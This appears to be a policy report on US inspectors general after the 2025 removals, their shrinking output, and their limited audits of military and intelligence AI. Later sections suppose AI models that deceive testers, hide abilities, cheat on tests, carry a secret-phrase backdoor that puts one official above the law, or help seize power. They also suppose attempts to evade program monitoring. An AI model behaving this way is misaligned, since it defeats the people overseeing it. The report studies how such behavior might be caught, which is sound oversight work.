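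The public evidence doesn't show that Trump removed anyone to stop an audit of a compartmented program. Atkinson had already done what Trump objected to, so his removal looks like punishment, and perhaps a warning to his successors. The 2025 dismissals covered so many agencies that they are hard to tie to any single case. Phyllis Fong, the Agriculture Department's IG, had been investigating Elon Musk's company Neuralink over its treatment of test animals, but Trump dismissed her along with IGs who had no known dispute with anyone close to him.

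Fear of removal presumably makes some IGs more cautious, but it doesn't silence all of them. Cuffari, who kept his job through the 2025 dismissals, accused his department of obstruction a year later.

Acting IGs are easier to replace because a President doesn't have to remove anyone from a permanent post. By September 2025, Trump had replaced the acting heads of three IG offices, according to Government Executive. One was René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts.

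## How have the offices worked since the 2025 removals?

Inspectors general (IGs) have published less since President Trump's 2025 removals, but some have still investigated the people who run their agencies. In December 2025, for example, the Defense IG's office reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of coming air strikes from his own phone. The offices' record is probably a better test of their independence than the law on removals, though much less of the intelligence IGs' work is public.

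### Fewer staff and fewer reports

About a third of Senate-confirmed IG posts were vacant when Trump took office in January 2025. More than 70% were vacant by the time he proposed his 2027 budget, according to Piper's *Weakening the watchdogs*, an analysis for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) reported in *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant* (2026) that 55% of 38 posts were vacant at the end of 2025. The two groups evidently count differently.

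The offices have also lost staff. By 31 May 2026, the average Cabinet department's IG office was 19% smaller than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Defense IG's office shrank from 1,874 people in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026, as Pasternak (2026) reported in *Undoing Accountability*.

The Partnership also counted the reports that Cabinet department IGs issued between October 2025 and March 2026. On average, they issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020 to 2024. NOTUS published the same figures in August 2026 and said they were compared with the same half of each earlier year. The Education Department's IG issued 66% fewer audit reports, while two departments' IGs issued more. These are raw counts, so a review of one building counts the same as a review of a whole program.

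The removals may not be the main reason for the fall. The 43-day government shutdown that autumn covered nearly a quarter of the six months, and none of the comparison years had one of similar length. The Partnership mentioned the shutdown when it explained why IGs' semiannual reports were late, but not when it discussed the drop in output. The earlier average may also be unusually high, because IGs then had a huge amount of pandemic spending to check.

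Staff losses probably explain part of the fall too. The IG offices at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments lost the largest shares of their staff, between 25% and 31%, and their investigative reports fell the most, by 54% to 59%. Some of these departures were voluntary. House Oversight Democrats (2025) described one IG office that expected to be 31% smaller than in 2024 as more people accepted the administration's offer of deferred resignation. The administration made that offer across the government, so the losses don't by themselves show that it was targeting IGs. But Piper found that the five departmental offices facing the steepest combined cuts had all lost their IGs early in the administration and had no pending nominee.

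An audit can take a year or more, so some effects of the removals may not have appeared yet. The count also leaves out the CIA and Intelligence Community IGs, because neither works for a Cabinet department.

### Acting officials and political appointees

Most of the vacant offices have acting heads or career officials in charge. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article on presidential power in the newsletter Executive Functions, argues that the 2022 limits on who can fill a vacancy have worked better than people realize. Whenever Trump has passed over the deputy who would normally take over, he seems to have chosen someone the law allows and sent Congress an explanation. In his letters, he adds that he is not conceding that Congress can limit his power to remove officials.

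The Senate has been a weaker barrier. By early 2026 it had confirmed eight of Trump's IG nominees, including those for the Defense Department, the CIA and the Intelligence Community. Pasternak reported that six of the eight had held political or policy posts in Trump's administrations, and that at least three had worked for the official they now had to oversee. Cheryl Mason, for example, advised the Secretary of Veterans Affairs until July 2025 and became that department's IG in August. Pasternak found only one earlier appointment with a comparable conflict, in 1981.

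An IG who used to work for the Secretary may know where to look for problems, but may also be reluctant to embarrass a former boss. The new IG for Health and Human Services, T. March Bell, has described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump". Executive Functions concludes that career officials in acting roles are better for oversight than dozens of Senate-confirmed allies of the president would be.

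There seems to be little research that could settle how the offices have worked since the removals. An acting IG may hesitate to start a long or controversial review, but Steven Stebbins, a career official, was an acting IG when he issued the evaluation of Hegseth. An IG with a political background can also pursue a controversial case. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom the Senate confirmed as the Labor Department's IG in December 2025, investigated Trump's Labor Secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, over alleged travel fraud and other misconduct. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned.

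### The Intelligence Community inspector general under Fox

The Senate confirmed Christopher Fox as Intelligence Community IG in October 2025. He had been a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, and acting chief of the office that handled her agency's public records requests, classification reviews and declassification, including documents for Congress. As IG, he inherited the stalled whistleblower complaint about Gabbard. The most obvious conflict of interest ended when she left in June 2026.

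According to CREW, Gabbard dismissed a senior lawyer in the IG's office in 2025 and installed an adviser there who reported to her. CREW thought the move might have been illegal.

Fox has reorganized the office's six divisions into four offices for audits and inspections, investigations and complaints, legal advice, and administration. The staff who receive whistleblowers' disclosures now work in the same office as the investigators. He also moved the staff from a leased commercial building to five smaller sites in the Director's facilities. Fox says this saves money and makes the office easier for whistleblowers to reach, though an employee might not want to go to the Director's facilities to complain about the Director. A new branch reviews long-open cases and helps Fox decide which to close. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this frees up investigators or allows the office to drop awkward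 cases.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General issued five audit and inspection reports with 30 recommendations, mainly about financial management and keeping the government running in an emergency. The office also completed 11 investigations and reviewed hundreds of reports from banks about suspicious transactions, looking for possible crimes. It issued no subpoenas. This work is useful, but most of it is unlikely to upset a Director. The classified version of the office's report on this period may contain more sensitive reviews.

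Fox told Congress that his office had faced "substantive delays" in getting information from intelligence agencies and their IGs, and asked for systems that would give his staff direct access. He also started a government-wide evaluation of how well certain agencies, most of them outside the intelligence community, can oversee their own intelligence work.

### The Signal evaluation

On 15 March 2025, US forces attacked the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. About two hours before the first strikes, Hegseth posted details of the operation in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser had added the editor of *The Atlantic* to the chat by mistake, and the magazine published the messages later that month. On 26 March, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Defense IG's office to investigate. Stebbins opened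 an evaluation on 3 April, according to the DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2025).

The DoD OIG finished its report on 2 December and published a redacted version two days later. The office found that Hegseth had sent the number of piloted US aircraft and their strike times over an unapproved network (DoD OIG, 2025). Some of this information matched an email the operation's commander had classified as Secret. Disclosure could have endangered the pilots and the mission. The office also found that Hegseth had broken the rule against using a personal device and an unapproved app for nonpublic information, and that the Department had not kept the messages as the law requires.

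Hegseth declined an interview and wouldn't let investigators examine his phone. In a written statement on 25 July, he said he had shared only general details that either weren't classified or that he could safely declassify. The office accepted that a Secretary of Defense has the authority to decide this. His spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) pointed out that it wasn't. The office had sided with Hegseth on very little beyond his authority to declassify the information.

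The evaluation is good evidence that an acting IG could still criticize a Secretary in 2025. The strikes were military operations, so Hegseth could probably have used his prohibition power to stop the evaluation. Executive Functions suggests he didn't because the episode was hard to defend and senators from both parties had asked for the review.

An investigation like the Defense IG's inquiry into Hegseth's Signal messages would be harder in a compartmented AI program. The Department gave investigators only some of the messages because others had been automatically deleted, so they relied partly on *The Atlantic*'s transcript. Investigators of a secret program would be unlikely to have a journalist's transcript. The Defense IG also can't subpoena a serving federal employee, so it couldn't make Hegseth talk. News From The States reported that officials told investigators he had used other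 Signal groups for department business, and that he declined to provide information about one in which he had allegedly posted the same attack plans.

The office also had no jurisdiction over the White House, so it didn't answer the senators' question about how White House policies differed from the Department's. It made one recommendation, about how the military command marks classified emails. A companion report by the DoD OIG (2025) recommended better training for senior officials.

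### The boat strikes

Platte Moring, a political appointee in Trump's first term, became the Defense IG later that December. He soon froze his staff's proposal to review how the military chose targets in its strikes on suspected drug boats, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Executive Functions. He worried that the review could become "highly political" and wanted to consult the Department's leaders first. An IG is a much weaker check on leaders if he needs their approval before reviewing their decisions.

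But the office did open a review. It told officials in a letter of 11 May 2026 that it would evaluate whether the military had followed its six-phase targeting process in strikes that had killed nearly 200 people since September (AP, *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate U.S. military's boat strikes in Latin America*, 2026). The office told Bloomberg Government (2026) that it had started the review on its own initiative, without a request from Congress. The review seems to concern the process more than whether the strikes were legal, but it still weakens the claim that Moring would avoid the subject altogether.

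### Hegseth's new rules for complaints

While Stebbins was still evaluating him, Hegseth told senior military leaders on 30 September 2025 that the IG process "has been weaponized" and promised an end to frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025) describes the changes he ordered that day. IG offices must decide within seven days whether a complaint is credible enough to investigate. They must also update the complainant, the subject and the subject's commander every 14 days, and develop procedures for people who repeatedly complain without credible evidence. According to House Oversight Democrats, the order also generally bars investigating complaints made more than a year after the event unless there is compelling new evidence.

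Hegseth's order doesn't seem to bind the Defense IG, though that office could adopt its changes voluntarily. MeriTalk reported that Hegseth addressed the order to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who have their own IGs, and told them to coordinate with the Defense IG's office. He would need to use his prohibition power to block a Defense IG investigation. The order's changes can't override the timetable that Congress set for urgent concerns.

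The promised ban on anonymous complaints was narrower than Hegseth's speech suggested. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announced Memorandums* (2025) include an order replacing anonymous reporting with confidential reporting in the military's equal opportunity program, which is separate from the IGs.

Hegseth had a point about the old process. Some current and former officials told Reuters (2025) that people in the military do use complaints to settle scores, and that a long investigation can delay an innocent officer's promotion. Faith Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought the credibility check and regular updates could help. But seven days is very little time to assess a claim that a secret model is hiding what it can do. An Army engineer might also need to complain several times as new test results came in. Andrew Bakaj, a whistleblower lawyer,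 said a former client who reviewed contracts had complained repeatedly, and that one of her last complaints helped expose a multimillion-dollar fraud.

### Who checks the inspectors general?

The Integrity Committee of CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, handles complaints about inspectors general and their senior staff. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. It opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. One program manager decided which complaints were frivolous, without the second review by a lawyer that the committee's policy required.

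GAO examined five of the completed investigations. The law sets a limit of 150 days, but the fastest took 427 and the slowest 1,246. The committee's final reports sometimes reached different conclusions from the investigators without explaining why in detail. Five cases are too few to represent all 15, but missing the deadline in every one is still poor. CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations.

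These findings support the argument that IGs needed more accountability. An IG can damage a career with a careless report, and an official with a legitimate grievance might wait three years for an answer. *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the Republican-led House Oversight Committee demanded more documents from CIGIE after the audit. Even a finding of misconduct may have no consequences. President Biden did not discipline Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, after CIGIE's Integrity Committee found in 2024 that he had committed misconduct.

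The administration made the problem worse on 26 September 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told CIGIE that it would release no money for the coming fiscal year. Most of CIGIE's money comes from the IG offices, and CIGIE already had funds in its account, so withholding the money saved taxpayers little. CIGIE's acting chair warned that the decision would force it to furlough 25 employees and disrupt training, whistleblower hotlines and the Integrity Committee. The websites of at least 15 IG offices also went down. An OMB spokesperson said that IGs had become "corrupt, partisan" and that Americans would no longer fund them.

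Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, urged OMB to reverse the decision. OMB later released only "a fraction" of the money, according to CREW. In 2026 the IGs elected Mason, the Veterans Affairs IG, to lead CIGIE. A House bill would abolish the council and transfer some of its functions. A group of nonprofits opposed the plan in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). The intelligence IGs have their own coordinating forum, so losing CIGIE would probably affect them less than most other IGs.

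## What have inspectors general examined in AI so far?

Inspectors general (IGs) have mostly checked whether agencies have AI policies, plans and officials in charge of them. No public report seems to describe an IG at a defense or intelligence agency testing how a model behaves. Some of their AI reviews are classified, so they may have done more than outsiders can see.

### The first reviews

In May 2019, Michael Atkinson, then the Intelligence Community IG, noted plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI for national security, but saw little sign that anyone was giving priority to funding its oversight. He warned that this imbalance could lead to an "accountability deficit", Strout reported in the trade publication C4ISRNET.

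By that November, his office was still finding out what it would have to audit. It had begun listing the intelligence agencies' existing and planned AI projects, according to Federal Times. It had also compiled a list of courses for its staff and was exploring a group in which IG offices would share what they knew about AI.

In 2020, the Defense IG's office audited how well AI data was protected. It found that parts of the Defense Department and its contractors did not consistently use basic safeguards, such as strong passwords and vulnerability scans. In 2022, it reported on how the Department managed the contracts for Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in images and video. Auditors already knew how to check passwords and contracts, so they could do this work without judging the AI itself.

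### The audits Congress ordered

In December 2022, Congress required the inspectors general who oversee intelligence agencies to audit those agencies' work on AI within two years. The audits had to cover what each agency was doing to develop and acquire AI, how far it had carried out the new law, and what was stopping it from adopting AI faster. The inspectors general had to address ethics and reliability mainly by checking whether agencies followed the Director of National Intelligence's guidance on them.

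The most detailed public report is the Department of Justice OIG's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The auditors interviewed officials, read policies and checked both agencies against 15 provisions of the law. Ten of the 15 couldn't be completed until the Director's office acted. Of the other five, the FBI had met three and the DEA's small intelligence office had met four. The FBI had an AI policy, an ethics council and an inventory of its AI uses. The DEA office had a single AI tool, supplied by another agency, and the auditors encouraged it to explore AI more actively.

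The Department of Energy OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that the Department's intelligence office had met one of 13 requirements, and that 11 of the remaining 12 depended on the Director. The Department accepted all three recommendations, on funding, training and an overdue report to Congress.

The Energy audit left out AI that the Department's national laboratories develop for other intelligence agencies with those agencies' money. A laboratory might well train a secret model for the CIA under such an arrangement. The CIA's IG could presumably review it, but no public report shows that any IG has looked at such work.

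Both audits identified the Director's office as the main bottleneck. The Intelligence Community Inspector General, who is responsible for overseeing that office, was much less critical. The IG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) states that auditors found "some barriers" to faster adoption but made no recommendations because the Director's office was still making progress. By then some deadlines were well past. Guidelines on choosing new technology projects had been due in June 2023, and the Energy auditors didn't expect them until 2025. The Intelligence Community IG may have been more critical in the classified annex, and reported that its discussions with Congress about the subject later led to several AI provisions in the 2026 intelligence authorization act.

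### The Defense inspector general's reviews

The Defense IG's office began evaluating the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in early 2024. A spokeswoman told DefenseScoop (2024) that the IG's office itself had chosen the subject, as part of a continuing series on AI. The IG's office planned to examine how the AI office made policy and how it bought AI. It dropped the purchasing half after finding that the policy was badly overdue, and said it would consider reviewing purchasing later. No such review seems to have become public.

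The DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) found that the directive that would define the AI office's role had been due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. Officials said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The DoD OIG made two recommendations and closed one immediately because the AI office had already finished a plan for carrying out the Department's AI strategy.

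The other recommendation took longer. In June 2026, the DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced the start of a review of unfinished recommendations from five earlier reports, including this one. The directive existed by October, so the Department had done at least part of what the IG wanted, more than two years late. Two of the five reports were about quantum technologies. Another two were classified evaluations, one from 2023 on how defense intelligence agencies use language technology and one from February 2026 on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated Maven.

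Other evaluations might look more closely at how AI systems behave. In September 2025, the DoD OIG (2025) announced an evaluation of the military's efforts to use AI to medically prescreen recruits. Defense Daily reported that the Defense and National Security Agency (NSA) IGs have also announced a joint evaluation of AI in signals intelligence. Its stated objective is to assess whether the NSA is following official guidance, but that would be hard to do well without learning something about how the systems perform.

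Auditors have to divide their time between AI and other subjects. The DoD OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025) explains that the office chooses projects based on its legal duties, the Department's priorities and main challenges, and available resources. It can add projects during the year, for example after a hotline complaint. In November 2026, days after the Department failed its ninth audit in a row, the office ranked eliminating fraud and achieving a clean financial audit among the Department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*, 2026).

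The Intelligence Community IG has even less capacity for discretionary work. In the six months to March 2025, it delayed or deferred all such work to catch up on reviews that Congress had ordered. A year later it had 12 audits and inspections under way, none with AI in its title. If Congress wants another AI audit from this office, it will probably have to order one.

### How much there is to check

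The best public measure of the task comes from GAO, which works for Congress and is not an IG. The Secretary of Defense can't use the prohibition power against GAO.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reported that the Defense Department had counted 378 uses of AI as of February. The examples auditors examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. GAO asked ten parts of the Department about one use each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), officials said in four cases that no requirements matched the Department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten cases can't represent all 378, but officials should be able to answer such basic questions.

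The Department's own checks on AI are limited. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that its responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and fix the staffing.

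An IG normally saves time by relying on an agency's internal checks once auditors have confirmed that they work. If the agency has few people doing those checks, the IG has to do more of the testing.

The Department also wants to move faster. The Department of War (2026) set out a project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. IGs could start with the uses that might get people killed rather than audit all 378, many of which are presumably mundane. But they would need a complete list, and the one the Department compiled may leave out compartmented programs.

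### What is missing

Civilian IGs have begun to examine AI too. The Agriculture Department's IG found that the department lacked required security and governance controls for its AI, according to FEDmanager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*. The table sorts the main public reviews by subject.

| Subject | What IGs have examined | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
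| Contracts | Management of Project Maven's contracts | Whether contracts for advanced models secure access to logs and a right to test |
| Security | Protection of AI data at Defense; AI security controls at Agriculture | Whether a spy or an insider could steal a model's weights |
| Workforce | Hiring problems at the FBI and the drug agency; training at Energy | Whether the officials who approve a model can understand its test results |
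| Policy compliance | The intelligence audits of 2024; the Defense AI office | Whether teams follow the policies once they exist |
| Model behavior | Nothing public at a defense or intelligence agency | Whether a model has hidden abilities, cheats on tests or ignores instructions |

The gap in contracts would be fairly easy to fill and may be getting more urgent. GAO found that the Defense Department was one of four agencies whose policies did not require staff to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked.

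The gap in reviews of model behavior matters most for a secret program to build a highly capable model. An agency could have complete policies, a full responsible-AI office and a well-run contract, and still be using a model that deceives its testers.

### What an audit of a frontier model would take

Auditors who aren't AI specialists could still do some useful checks on a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time. They could take the test results an agency relied on, trace a sample back to the original transcripts, and compare the number of tests run with the number reported. That would catch a manager who had left out the failures. The work would be slow and require complete logs.

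Repeating the tests is harder. The auditors would need the version of the model that the agency uses, with the same instructions and tools, and enough processors in a facility cleared for the program. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so someone with statistical training would have to decide how many runs are enough.

Neither exercise would reveal a danger that the developers' tests had missed. To find one, the IG would need engineers to write new tests and keep them secret from the developers. They would try to draw out abilities the model doesn't normally show, perhaps by training a copy of it further, and check whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. To test an AI agent, they would also need a realistic copy of the networks it works in, so that it could misbehave without doing damage. Security specialists would separately try to steal the model's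 weights or get around the program's monitoring.

The auditors would also need a standard to judge the results against. GAO's framework of key practices for AI covers everything from design to monitoring after a system is in use. Auditors can use it to decide what to ask, but it is too general to specify how often a particular model may fail before it is unsafe to use.

Little is known about whether IG offices have people who can do this. The Energy audit came from an office of cyber assessments and data analytics, and the official who signed the Defense IG's AI evaluation runs a space, intelligence and engineering branch. These titles suggest some technical skill, but not necessarily experience with frontier models. The Intelligence Community IG uses permanent staff, contractors and people on loan from intelligence agencies, and keeps further details classified. Borrowing an AI engineer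 from the NSA might be the quickest way to fill a gap, but the engineer would later return to the NSA, as the CIA's inspectors once returned to the units they had inspected.

IG offices will probably struggle to hire technical staff. The Department of Justice OIG found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration both had trouble recruiting and keeping them. IG offices presumably want the same people, and many have shrunk since 2024. Outside expertise may not be enough either. The FBI told auditors that suppliers may build AI into their products and that it can't verify this because it doesn't usually get the technical details.

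### What the classified reviews might contain

The Defense Intelligence Agency's IG finished its audit on 20 December 2024. The public version, the DIA OIG's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2025), is one paragraph that gives the audit's objectives and the number of recommendations, which was ten. It doesn't describe the recommendations, so readers can't tell whether they concern missing paperwork or a model that fabricates intelligence.

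The NSA's IG published slightly more. The NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* includes a single sentence of findings on AI, which says that the agency could strengthen its governance and oversight of the technology. It also lists an "Evaluation of Agency Processes", which found that certain unnamed processes were effective. For some classified reports, outsiders get only a title and a notice that no redacted version is available, as with a February evaluation of intelligence sharing listed by the DoD OIG (2026).

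The lack of public reports on model behavior is therefore only weak evidence that IGs haven't tested any models. The evaluators who looked at Maven in 2026 may have measured how often it misidentified objects. The Intelligence Community IG was planning an inspection of a "sensitive" program in March 2026, which could be an AI program. But Congress asked mainly about policies and the pace of adoption, and there is little public evidence that the offices have the staff to examine much more.

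IGs could reveal more about their classified AI audits without giving away secrets. The Defense Intelligence Agency's IG has already published the number of recommendations in one such audit. IGs could also publish how many recommendations remain open, and whether their auditors had used the model themselves or only read about it.

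## Can an audit keep up with fast AI decisions?

An audit usually can't keep up. A standard audit by an inspector general (IG) often takes a year or more, and in that time an agency could approve a model, use it and replace it. A late audit can still fix a bad contract or stop managers from skipping tests, but it can't bring back model weights that someone has copied. IGs have quicker ways to work, but most of these methods make the IG more dependent on the people under review.

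### How long an audit takes

DoD OIG's *The Audit Process* describes the usual steps of an audit. An audit can start from a law, a request from Congress, a hotline complaint or the office's own view of the risks. The office announces the audit, and the auditors meet officials, visit sites and decide what to test. During fieldwork they interview people, read documents and analyze data. They show the agency an informal draft, send a formal one for comment, and issue the final report. A follow-up office tracks each recommendation until the agency has carried it out.

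An audit of a secret program also requires a classification review, in which officials check what the draft report reveals and who may read it. The Defense IG's chart doesn't show this step, but GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) lists a separate agency review for drafts that contain classified or sensitive information.

Audits can be slow to start. In May 2026, DoW OIG (2026) announced an evaluation that senators had requested the previous October, although the government shutdown explains some of that delay.

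The clearest figures on how long whole audits take come from the Homeland Security IG's office. GAO found that the office finished 79 of 102 audits within a year in fiscal year 2017, but only 7 of 67 in fiscal year 2020, when 35 took more than 18 months. GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) linked the office's wider problems to frequent changes of leadership, and criticized the office for not finding out why its work had slowed. The office has since set target times and started tracking them. A better-run office would probably be faster, but the Defense IG still took eight months to evaluate Pete Hegseth's Signal messages, even though that evaluation concerned a single episode.

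Auditors don't control how long some parts of an audit take. The Defense Department usually has 30 days to comment on a GAO draft. From November 2023 to May 2024 it took 36 days on average, and in one case 145, according to GAO's *Third Semiannual Report Examining Delays*. MeriTalk reported that the Department's security reviews of drafts had averaged 31 days in an earlier period. GAO found that the average time for security and sensitivity reviews rose by 58% over the two years to November 2024. These figures are for GAO's drafts, but an IG's draft on a compartmented program might well take longer, since fewer officials could read it.

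### What a year means for a model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

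At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 12-month audit spans about 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase. If the best model could handle three-hour tasks when the audit opened, the best model at the end could handle tasks of about 30 hours. An 18-month audit spans five doublings, a 32-fold increase. Even at the older rate of one doubling every six or seven months, a year would bring a three- or fourfold increase.

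Specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress too. On 14 January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks later, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous, or let it do ten times as much of an agency's work. METR (2026) warned that time horizons vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

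Models also do worse on real work than on METR's tidy tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own figures. The rate of improvement on METR's tasks is better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varies the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

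The main consequence for oversight is that findings about what a model can do go out of date quickly. If auditors establish in the second month that a model can't break into a well-defended network, the agency may be using a model that can by the time the report comes out. A finding that nobody reads the test results before approving a model could stay true for several generations of models. Auditors should probably put more effort into findings about the agency's practices, and name the exact model version whenever they report what a model can do.

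Testing the model need not be the slow part of an audit. A full METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Outsiders can also report quickly on a company's internal work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted evidence. An IG could usefully include a similar disclosure in the public version of a classified report.

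### Which decisions can wait

How much a slow audit matters depends on whether anyone can undo the decision.

| Decision | What could still change a year later |
|---|---|
| Signing a contract with weak terms | The agency can renegotiate it or choose another supplier |
| Leaving safety posts empty | The agency can fill them |
| Repeatedly approving models without proper tests | The agency can test the next one, and retest those in use |
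| Deploying a model | The agency can withdraw it, but can't undo what it has already done |
| Copying or releasing a model's weights | Very little, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
| Embedding a hidden instruction | Engineers can retrain or replace the model, if someone finds the instruction |
| Using AI to seize power | Perhaps nothing |

A hidden instruction is a behavior built into a model that appears only under certain conditions. An engineer might train a model to act normally in every test but to put one official's orders above the law when given a secret phrase. Even a timely audit could then miss the behavior, since ordinary test results would look fine. Meanwhile, other agencies might start using copies of the model.

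An illegal seizure of power is the worst case for an IG. Someone attempting one normally needs soldiers, analysts and officials to go along, and some of them will refuse or tell someone. AI systems that replaced these people might do neither. A group that had already pushed aside the agency head and Congress could also ignore an IG's report.

### When there is no rule to check

Auditors normally reach a finding by comparing what happened with what should have happened. This works well when an agency has written down what it will do. In May 2026, for example, DoW OIG (2026) published an evaluation of whether the Defense Department had followed its own plan for reducing harm to civilians, including the plan's deadlines.

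Nuclear safety has many more written standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear plants, and its IG checks whether the agency follows the law and its own regulations and policies. According to NRC OIG's *Fiscal Year 2025 Performance Report* (2025), the NRC agreed to every recommendation in the IG's safety work from 2022 to 2025. That is a good record, though the recommendations may have been easy to accept.

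The people running an AI program can make its most important choices before anyone has written a rule about them. Suppose a project director tells engineers to make a model prioritize the director's instructions over everyone else's. If no policy covers this, an auditor who checks only for compliance could truthfully report no violations. John Helgerson, by contrast, could compare the CIA's conduct with a written legal opinion.

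Auditors can also use general laws, expert advice or good practice elsewhere as a standard, and can report the lack of a rule as a problem. But the agency can argue that the auditors chose the wrong standard. If the agency agrees to write a rule, writing it takes more time. The Defense Department's directive for its AI office was more than two years late.

### What a late audit can still do

An official who expects an audit may behave better now, even if the report is a year away. This probably works for a manager who is tempted to leave a failed test out of a summary and hopes to be promoted later. It works less well on people who expect to leave soon or escape punishment. Few people faced consequences over the CIA's interrogations, for example. Someone using AI to take power would also expect to escape punishment, because they would expect to control the people who hand it out.

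Records may also show who approved a model and what that person knew, which prosecutors or Congress could use years later. An agency can save the exact version of a model it approved, so auditors could run new tests on it long afterwards, whereas Helgerson's staff could only watch tapes of past interrogations.

But the agency has to keep the weights, the instructions and the logs. An IG would do well to ask for all of them on the day the audit opens, before the auditors know which ones they need.

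### Management alerts

An IG can warn people before finishing an audit. Most offices can issue a management alert or advisory, a short report on one urgent problem. In January 2026, DoD OIG (2026) issued an advisory about concerns from a wider evaluation of the Department's work on quantum technologies.

An alert can get a warning out quickly without doing much to speed up the response. In May 2019, staff from the Homeland Security IG's office made an unannounced visit to a border facility in El Paso that was meant for 125 people and found about 900. The office published an alert roughly three weeks later. The Department agreed to act but gave a completion date of November 2020.

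The IG's staff in El Paso could count people in cells, but an alert that a model may be hiding its abilities would depend on judgment. A mistaken alert would make the next one easier to dismiss. An agency can also ask for a little more time to check the facts, and if the IG always agrees, alerts will lose their speed advantage over ordinary reports.

### Auditors inside the program

An early warning about a serious problem is much more useful than a polished report a year later. Congress created a special IG for the reconstruction of Iraq in 2004 and another for Afghanistan in 2008, and both kept staff in the country during reconstruction. In 2006, inspectors in Baghdad found sewage leaking through the ceilings of new barracks at the police college and reported it before they had finished their full assessment. In October 2012, the Afghanistan office warned US commanders partway through an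 investigation that a contractor had not properly installed barriers meant to keep insurgents from planting bombs under roads.

The two offices still found a great deal of waste only after the money had been spent. Their staff relied on the military for transport and protection, so they could visit fewer projects in Afghanistan as troops withdrew. Auditors inside an AI program would rely on it for computers, building access and explanations of how the model works. They might also start giving advice, and later have to audit a decision they had helped make.

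Nuclear power plants have a more permanent arrangement. The NRC has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. The owner must give them the same immediate access that regular employees have, and must not let staff announce that an inspector is coming. The NRC has generally moved inspectors to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

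Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's IG later found that the agency had let the plant postpone a safety inspection largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. Moving the inspectors around could not have prevented the delay, because senior agency staff made the decision.

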